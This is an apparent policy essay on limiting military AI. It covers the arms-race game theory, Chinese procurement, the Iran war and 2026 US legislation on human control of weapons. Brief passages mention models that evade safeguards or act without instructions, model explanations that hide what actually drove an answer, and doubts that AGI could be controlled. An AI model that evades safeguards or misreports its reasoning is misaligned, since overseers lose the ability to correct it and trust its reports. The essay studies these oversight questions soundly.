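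Google's employees had less success. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that on 27 April more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, demanded that the company reject classified military work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed a deal allowing that work at 4 p.m. the same day. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust their leaders to sign good contracts.

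In 2018, a petition and the threat of resignations were enough to make Google change course. Current and former employees told Fortune that this leverage has since weakened. The replacement argument is part of the reason, because Google's managers can now point out that competitors do the same work, whereas in 2018 they were defending an unusual contract.

In May, workers at DeepMind's British offices asked Google to recognise two unions. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this would be the first union at a frontier AI lab. In a ballot of only those DeepMind staff who belonged to one of the unions, 98 per cent voted in favour, Middle East Eye reported. The workers want Google to restore its old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Some are considering "research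 strikes", which could disrupt Google's work far more than a letter because the people who train its next model are hard to replace.

Outsiders may have had more influence in court. Hours after Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They warned that the punishment would harm American competitiveness in AI. When Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation later that month, she noted that many such briefs had described harm to the public, including a chilling effect on debate about AI safety. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials urged the appeals court in Washington to reconsider its ruling in the Pentagon's favor, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent.

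These briefs helped to defend a company's right to refuse without punishment. They could not make its competitors refuse as well.

### Antitrust law

If the heads of the five companies had agreed to refuse together, they might have broken the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and businesses harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding by its members, although the society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city government paid them more.

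The lawyers wanted higher fees, whereas AI companies that refused a military use would be giving up money. A court might therefore treat the companies more leniently. But their counsel could not promise this, and the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, also defended the designation of Anthropic.

Each company can set its red lines independently and announce them publicly without this risk, even if it knows that others have announced the same ones. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, because the courts generally protect such lobbying as political speech.

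Some senators wanted to go further. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. The wording of any such exemption would matter, because permission to share research on dangerous models would not necessarily let companies agree on which customers or uses to turn down.

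### Models that nobody can withdraw

Even a lawful agreement between all the leading developers would leave the Pentagon with open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, it cannot withdraw the model, and anyone can copy it, run it on their own computers and retrain it to refuse less. A licence could forbid military use, but a copyright owner who sues the American government can generally win only money, not an order to stop.

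Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command is preparing for the possibility that its operators "want an open-source made-in-China model". No American company's red lines would apply to such a model, though it would need careful testing because its makers could have hidden a weakness in it.

Open-weight models therefore limit the effect of a refusal, even if every company with a closed model joined it. If the best open-weight models were six months behind the best closed ones, the companies could set the armed forces back by about six months, plus the time needed to switch. That might give Congress enough time to act. The delay might also matter a great deal in a war, but only if an adversary had not been held back too.

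## Whether a state that holds back is overtaken

Governments apply the replacement argument to each other too. If the United States refuses to let software choose targets, the reasoning goes, China will allow it and win the next war. This arms race argument has three premises:

1. Military AI gives a decisive edge to the state that deploys it first.
2. Rivals will not hold back.
3. No state can check whether a rival is holding back.

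The argument that a state which holds back will be overtaken depends on three premises: frontier AI gives a large military edge, rivals will not also hold back, and a government could not see a rival begin to deploy it in time to respond. If any of these is false, a state can hold back without falling far behind.

### The security dilemma

States can enter an arms race even if none of them wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping also made German trade and colonies vulnerable. No international authority can enforce a promise between states, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors.

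Military AI creates the same problem. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the Chinese military's tenders include many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines. A Chinese planner can regard this technology as defensive, but it makes American ships easier to find and therefore less safe. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. That is hard with targeting software, because the same program can pick targets for attack or defence.

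Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never considered what would happen if neither did. People who argue that a state must deploy AI because its rival might can easily overlook the same case.

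### Two payoff tables

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to deploy a new kind of military AI. Each cell gives invented payoffs, A's first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A deploys | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 5 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. A therefore deploys whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 1, when they could have had 3 by holding back. Trust alone doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by deploying.

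Now suppose that deploying alone is worth only 2.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all wait for the stag but may go hungry if one of them runs after a rabbit. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Restraint gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and deployment gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If each state thinks the other will probably hold back, both can do so and neither has a reason to cheat, but if each expects the other to deploy, both will deploy.

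A real case can change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt if the weapon endangers its owner. If a drone swarm has a 50% chance of working (worth 5) and a 50% chance of attacking its owner's troops (worth −1), deploying it alone is worth 2 on average. The same fault would make deployment by both sides worth less than 1, which strengthens the case for restraint.

Slow gains and verification can have the same effect. Suppose the rivalry lasts four years, and B needs eight months to notice that A has deployed and four more months to catch up. A then gets 5 for one year and 1 for each of the other three, an average of 2. B gets 0 for one year and 1 for each of the other three, an average of 0.75, so B also loses less by trusting A wrongly. Restraint is then better whenever *p* is above one fifth. But if A could keep its lead for more than two of the four years, A would again do better by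 deploying alone than under mutual restraint.

Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the main force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

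### How competitors give up safety

The payoff tables treat deployment as a yes-or-no choice, but states can also deploy with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

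Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

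More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety, and more information usually does too. The table shows results from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for a race with µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Risk of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows them all | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. If it leads by 0.3 and the enmity between teams, *e*, is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know its rival is close has less reason to cut precautions. Halving *e* also reduces the risk, from 60 to 20 per cent for five uninformed teams.

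Extra teams generally make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting precautions does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, so their model doesn't show that armies should hide their AI from each other. They mention agreements as a way out of the race. Their model also covers only a single race, whereas states can watch each other and respond for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make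 a slower pace harder to sustain.

The race model also cannot support the first premise of the arms race argument, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner's AI will be extremely powerful. A new version of Maven is unlikely to be the last one that matters, and its failure would harm some countries more than others.

### What the Chinese military is buying

Much of the public evidence comes from what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asks companies to sell it. Probasco and her colleagues examined a collection of more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to forecast social unrest, match intelligence reports to a target's location, and control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. None of the tenders was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they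 were for experiments.

More recent tenders name commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit that asked in August 2025 for a system using DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices list commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack" as uses for DeepSeek. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two US House committees found a request from May for four families of Chinese models that could write software and build agents on a military network with no internet connection.

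A tender proves that the PLA wants access, but not that it uses the technology, let alone relies on it. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say that tenders cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. There are some signs of progress beyond tenders. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defence companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA. The state arms maker Norinco has unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to Taipei Times (2025). Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in April that the PLA already uses AI to increase its combat power, according to The Washington Times (2026). Paparo sees secret intelligence but also has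 an interest in stressing the threat.

The second premise is therefore right that China is pursuing military AI. But American progress also helps China, so a faster American race may speed up China's military development too. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

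### Chinese worries about control

China's military also says publicly that it wants limits. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA's official newspaper for articles asserting that a human commander keeps final authority over AI. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while articles mentioning AI increased 2.6-fold. Lim treats the articles asserting commanders' authority as evidence of the position the military has committed itself to, not of what its officers believe.

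In January 2025 the same newspaper published Rong and Hu's (2025) *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an unusually frank essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at most tasks. Both teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. They ask whether people could control AGI at all, and they expect gaps between countries to tempt some to field immature weapons. They also fear that AGI would favour attack so strongly that striking first would become the best defence, creating new security dilemmas.

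Rong and Hu do not want China to stop. They urge readers to study AGI so as not to fall behind, and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack. The newspaper's editor added that nobody can halt the development of technology. Officers in both countries can have similar fears and still conclude that the other side leaves them no choice but to continue.

Their public agreement on human authority is hard to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how long an officer spends reviewing a proposed target. The third premise is therefore largely true of decision-support software, at least without inspectors or shared records. The PLA's tenders have also become harder to study, because the ones Probasco and her colleagues used are no longer online.

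### Whether AI has decided a war

The war with Iran came close to a case of one side deploying military AI alone, because Iran had no known equivalent to the American system Maven. American officials consider Maven's speed a distinct advantage in combat, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes, which gives the enemy little time to recover. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* credits two decades of new technology with giving American forces a "decisive advantage". Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the first day's strikes were nearly double the scale of those that opened the Iraq war in 2003.

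The advantage did not end the war in Iran. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help. Pinfold argues in *The illusion of the easy war* (2026), using both Iran and Ukraine as evidence, that technology is no substitute for resolve.

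These judgements are compatible, because AI probably helped American forces destroy targets faster, but destroying targets did not make Iran give in. Nobody knows how the war would have gone without AI. The war is also weak evidence about a battle between equals, in which a fleet that finds the other ten minutes sooner might sink it. The evidence for the first premise therefore supports the claim that AI gives an edge in combat, but not that this edge decides wars, and no war between two major AI powers has tested the premise.

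### Faster systems and looser safeguards

States can compete by acquiring better sensors, data, models and trained staff, or by skipping tests, dismissing reviewers and letting software fire sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints, and that it promotes secrecy, which hinders public debate. The pressure to take such shortcuts may be greatest on whoever is losing, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests.

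The arms race argument is a much stronger case for competing on capability than for removing safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues' model subtracts safety from a team's score, so every precaution is a handicap. This assumption is realistic for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, but it is often wrong for planned strikes, where a mistake wastes a weapon and leaves the real target intact.

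Suppose two air forces can each fire 200 missiles a day. The first has fast software that proposes 300 targets, 20 per cent of them wrong. If it fires at 200 of these at random, it hits about 160 real targets and wastes 40 missiles. The second tests its software and checks its files, so it proposes only 200 targets, 5 per cent of them wrong. It hits 190 real targets and wastes 10 missiles. The slower force does more damage because missiles are scarcer than targets. It also makes fewer mistakes that could kill civilians and turn allies against it.

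Unreliable systems can also force an army to stop using its own weapons, as when the United States took the Patriot offline in Iraq. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts can cause operational or strategic harm if they don't know when to question a machine's recommendation.

China has its own reliability problems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts worried about the PLA's data and its weak testing. Probasco and her colleagues say the PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, but Lim notes that some of them depend on those officers' reports. President Xi's purges have removed five of the seven members of China's top military commission. Officers who have seen their superiors removed have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that relies on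 their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Lim expects this to matter much less for systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

A rival that drops its safeguards may therefore fall behind. A government can also adopt safeguards that improve its own forces even if its rival doesn't, so the third premise applies only to restraint that reduces a state's military power.

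### The case against any delay

Supporters of speed can accept all this and still object to waiting, because armies learn which systems are reliable partly by using them. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, notes that the United States built 154 different airframes in the Second World War and that "maybe 10 of them mattered", according to Small Wars Journal. He wants the military to field just as many variants of LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, because nobody can predict which will succeed. A state that waited for its rival to move would begin the war with crews who had never used their tools.

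A state can also deploy software much faster than ships or missiles. It could test a targeting model in secret and install it in hundreds of headquarters overnight. Its rival might take far longer to notice than the eight months assumed earlier, and perhaps not find out until it was attacked. The longer the lead stays secret, the more the state gains by deploying alone.

The most serious objection is about how much a state could lose. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's lead in AI would be decisive, and that defeat would be worth −100. In the stag hunt, restraining alone would then be worth −5 on average instead of 0, and restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were above about 86 per cent. Few defence ministers are that sure of a rival's intentions. So even if the first premise is very doubtful, it can justify a great deal of caution about restraint.

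American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". America's margin over China is also in dispute today. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen models said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. But the Pentagon told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the performance gap with American ones during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). McFaul and Bresnick want to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which could also give the Pentagon more time for testing.

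Small chances of disaster also count against haste. If hurried deployment had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war worth −100, for example because an exercise was misread as an attack, that risk would reduce the average payoff by 5 too. Subtracting 5 from both of a state's payoffs for deploying in the stag hunt would more than cancel the effect of the feared defeat, and restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one seventh. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

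A state that fears being overtaken has good reason to keep developing military AI, train crews on it and watch what rivals do. That fear is a much weaker reason to skip a month-long test, because a rival is unlikely to win a war with one month's lead, and the test may catch a fault that would have helped the rival more than the extra month.

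## Limits that governments can set on their own forces

A government that wants its armed forces to wait for a month-long test can bind them with a directive, a purchasing condition, a funding ban or a statute. Officers have to obey all four, but these limits differ in who can undo them. That difference matters most in a crisis, when commanders have the strongest reasons to want a limit removed.

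### Who can undo a limit

A directive, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, is a minister's order to the ministry. The minister who issued it or any successor can rewrite it.

A purchasing condition is a term that a supplier must accept before the armed forces will buy. Officials who add the term to a contract can later agree with the supplier to remove it. If Congress requires the term, officials can't remove it, although they usually decide the details.

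A legislature can pass a funding ban, which forbids officials to spend money on something. Congress ended the American bombing of Cambodia this way in August 1973. Funding bans are laws too, but many lapse after a year unless renewed. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a draft of the yearly US defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), would extend four spending bans concerning the prison at Guantánamo Bay.

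A permanent statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, either with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

Suppose that in the middle of a war the Army wants a drone that searches for rocket launchers, but the drone is still waiting for its senior review. Under the directive, the deputy defense secretary can cite urgent military need and waive the review that afternoon. If a statute required the same review and had no waiver clause, the Pentagon would have to ask Congress to amend the law. Congress can do that quickly when it agrees on the need, as it did in 2001 when it authorised force against the September 11 attackers within three days. But the change would require several hundred legislators to vote for it in public, rather than one official to sign a waiver.

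Lawmakers often include waivers in statutes, which weaken the limits they set. If Congress copied all of Directive 3000.09 into law, it would copy the directive's waiver too, but the executive branch could no longer rewrite the rest on its own. President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that a Senate provision turning the directive into law would effectively override that order.

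Officials sometimes break statutes as well. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners held at Guantánamo for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully, but prosecutors charged nobody. A dead civilian's family would also struggle to enforce an AI statute, because American courts usually decline to review military operations abroad. Enforcement would fall mainly to Congress, which can cut budgets, block nominations and summon officials.

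### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced most of the year's bills on military AI within a few weeks of each other, partly in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The table gives each bill's main effect.

| Lead sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Gillibrand (2 June) | Forbid the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons |
| Kelly and Subramanyam (4 June) | Require human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons |
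| Schiff (8 June) | Require an accountable commander, limits on each attack, records and senior approval |
| Coons and Reed (8 June) | Require most of what the Senate committee later adopted |
| Slotkin | Protect people against domestic surveillance, in more specific terms than the committee's |
| Beyer (15 July) | Require human command responsibility for AI-enabled weapons |
| Banks and Gillibrand (October) | Make large AI suppliers report on their security and their models' behaviour |

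Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, working with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, which would change little at the Pentagon today but make the existing rules much harder to loosen. Representative Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, proposed a similar bill in the House, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which also covers weapons that use AI but are not autonomous.

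Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote a more demanding U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but Schiff's bill would require approval for every covered weapon before development and again before fielding, unless a listed exception applies. The bill's effect would depend on those exceptions and on whether lawyers treat a program such as Maven as part of a weapon.

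The most useful clause for a targeting staff may be a modest one that would require the interface to give operators timely feedback on the system, including on the quality and sufficiency of its data. A designer could satisfy this with a warning that the newest record on a building is ten years old. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data behind each target, the software's decision logic and the operators' actions, detailed enough for someone to review the attack later.

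Schiff would make a "designated commander" accountable for every attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. He defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, so in a campaign of 340 targets a day, that could be a general who never opens a target file. The general might be held accountable for the whole class of attacks, but the clause would do little about an officer who approved each one in twenty seconds.

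His rule for drones that lose their radio link is also looser than it appears. Such a drone could attack only what an operator had already selected, but the operator could select a general class of targets. For example, a commander who sent drones against enemy radars could let them keep attacking radars when jammed, but a drone whose pilot had picked out one truck could not switch to another truck of the same model.

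Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, joined Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, on a bill about suppliers. It is the only one in the table with a Republican as a lead sponsor, and it is a purchasing condition. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent. They would have to tell the Pentagon:

- who has access to their models' weights and training
- within 72 hours, about a national-security incident such as the theft of weights
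- within seven days, about a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model
- at least every 90 days, that their earlier information is still accurate and complete

The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Much would depend on whether officials counted a contract's ceiling or the money spent.

The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give officials earlier warning of a model that evades its safeguards or acts without instructions. But its guidance to suppliers would be voluntary, and it mainly concerns how companies protect and monitor their models rather than how soldiers use them. Suppliers also can't report faults they don't see. If a model on a classified network keeps leaving dates out of target summaries, the Pentagon's own staff will discover it, not the supplier.

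### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA in June. It built the AI provisions on the bill by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the panel that handles defence spending, and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill. Arms Control Today reports that the Republican majority accepted the language into the draft's base text, so Democrats did not have to force a vote on it.

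The committee kept the directive's undefined standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but listed requirements for a system. People must be able to supervise it and to intervene or end its operation. It must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it must supply enough data for people to monitor it. These requirements cover the machine but not the operator's workload, so a system could meet them even if one exhausted operator had to watch twenty drones.

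Ending an attack is also hard when jamming cuts the radio link, because no command can reach the drone. Engineers would need to build in a limit beforehand, for example by making the drone turn back after an hour or at the edge of a marked area.

The committee's draft would also require records of target selection "data and logic". Records of the data would have helped the investigators of the Minab school strike, who needed to know which old record had put the building on a target list and who had looked at it since. A language model's logic is harder to record, because researchers have repeatedly found that a model's plausible explanation for its answer can leave out what actually influenced it. The Pentagon would do better to save the model's version, its inputs, its output and the officer's changes, so that someone could rerun the request.

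The strongest reason to create the committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses is that it would help reveal rare faults. Suppose a model gets a date wrong in one summary in 10,000, and each headquarters produces 2,000 summaries a year. A single headquarters would see the error about once in five years and might mistake it for a typing error. Fifty headquarters sharing reports would see about ten cases a year, enough for an analyst to notice. The repository would work only if officers reported their own near misses. American civil aviation encourages pilots to do so by waiving penalties for many honest mistakes, and the armed forces would probably need to make a similar promise.

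The committee would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also bar lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The word "appropriate" makes the ban on lethal force vague. The nuclear ban is clear, but no American leader openly proposes what it forbids, and the Biden administration had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for such decisions. A statute would bind later presidents, who could otherwise abandon that promise without telling anyone.

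The nuclear ban would still allow AI to influence the person who decides. In 1983 Soviet early-warning software reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A president who received a false warning from an AI system, with a confidently worded summary and a ranked list of responses, would still be making the decision. Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting would have removed part of that influence, but the committee left it out.

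The draft would also forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law. That seems to cover the million profiles that a model could build from a broker's location data. The ban would protect a foreign tourist in Chicago but not an American in Paris, whereas Anthropic's red line protected Americans. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's protections are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. Lawyers could exploit any vagueness about what counts as profiling.

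Even so, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technologies. Its draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with responsibilities ranging from joint training to operational use. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, this could be the first new combatant command since Space Command in 2019. Most of the committee's framework would therefore shape the military expansion of AI, while other parts of the draft would speed it up. The two aims are compatible if testers can keep up, but the committee assigned much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds.

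### The negotiated bill of December 2026

A committee's draft is several steps from becoming law. The House and Senate usually prepare separate versions of the NDAA, negotiators settle on a common text, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs or vetoes it. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate had only its committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

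The House and Senate versions differed. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the House ordered updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, which would leave the Pentagon to write the rules. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as generally friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, with many reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel until they meet set goals. In late October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put robust AI limits into the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

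The House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page negotiated text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It was not yet law that evening. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded after that Friday.

It remains unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's AI framework survived the negotiations. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and on the availability of its annual reports, which the Pentagon had taken off its website. Other sections cover autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a pilot programme to secure the data that AI systems use.

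Committee approval does not reliably predict what stays in a bill. Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026) reports that measures to integrate American and Israeli defence work dropped out of the bill. The research part of the Senate committee's draft also contained two limits on the travel money of Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, but that part of the negotiated text contains neither. If the AI framework has also been dropped, its sponsors can try again in next year's act. They would also have to reintroduce any of their separate bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends and unpassed bills lapse.

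### Outside the United States

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because the union's treaties leave national security to the member states. Constantin concludes that a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on and no regulator to turn to.

The exclusion covers only military use of a model, so a company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the act's rules for general-purpose models. European officials can therefore examine the model but cannot regulate how the army uses it.

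In 2021 the European Union set a stricter limit on its own spending, barring the European Defence Fund, worth nearly €8 billion over seven years, from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to attack people. The rule is legally binding, and meaningful human control is the standard that campaigners favour. The rule allows work on defences against such weapons, and it does not prevent France or Germany from developing them with national funds.

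Britain relies on policy rather than legislation. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and human political control of nuclear weapons at all times. A House of Lords committee urged ministers in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. A defence secretary can change the policy without a vote in Parliament. Ministers cannot do the same with the ban on cluster bombs, because it is set by a 2010 act of Parliament, under which anyone who uses one can go to prison for up to 14 years.

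States can restrict their own forces before their rivals do. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before most of the world's governments agreed a treaty against them, and cluster munitions in 2006, also before a treaty. In 2018 its parliament passed only a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the government to support a ban. Belgium's example also has limited relevance for the United States, because a small NATO country gives up little security by renouncing a weapon when its allies will defend it anyway.

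### What the public thinks

Polls find more opposition than support for autonomous weapons, but the results depend on the question asked. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted these weapons with drones that people control, and asked how respondents felt about the use of such autonomous weapons in war. Overall, 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour. In the United States, 55 per cent were opposed.

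A campaign for a ban sponsored the survey, and the wording gave no military reason for having the weapons. Michael Horowitz, who also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiment on automation bias, gave Americans such reasons in survey experiments published in 2016. Respondents became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. These are the two arguments the Pentagon makes most often.

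Both surveys predate the military use of chatbots, and neither asked about software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. A better poll would describe this kind of software, give half the sample the argument about protecting troops and the other half the argument about mistaken strikes, and ask everyone whether Congress should set the rules. Until someone runs such a poll, legislators have some justification for claiming that the public supports a limit on autonomous weapons, but they are guessing about public support for limits on software that helps officers make decisions.

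### Which limits would work, and which could pass

| Option | Stop, slow or shape? | Could classified use escape it? | Is there a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Slows and shapes | Yes, through a waiver that the public may never see | It needs none |
| Reports from suppliers | Shapes | Largely, because suppliers cannot see how the military uses their models | Untested, but both parties have a sponsor |
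| Funding ban on a named use | Stops, often for a year at a time | Possibly, through a secret exception | Untested for military AI |
| Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Stops a use that nobody openly plans | Not easily, but AI advice could still sway the decision | In the Senate committee |
| Ban on profiling people in the United States | Stops | Possibly, through definitions or another agency | In the Senate committee |
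| Supervision, off switches and target records | Shapes, and slows a little | Only if nobody with a clearance checks | In the Senate committee |

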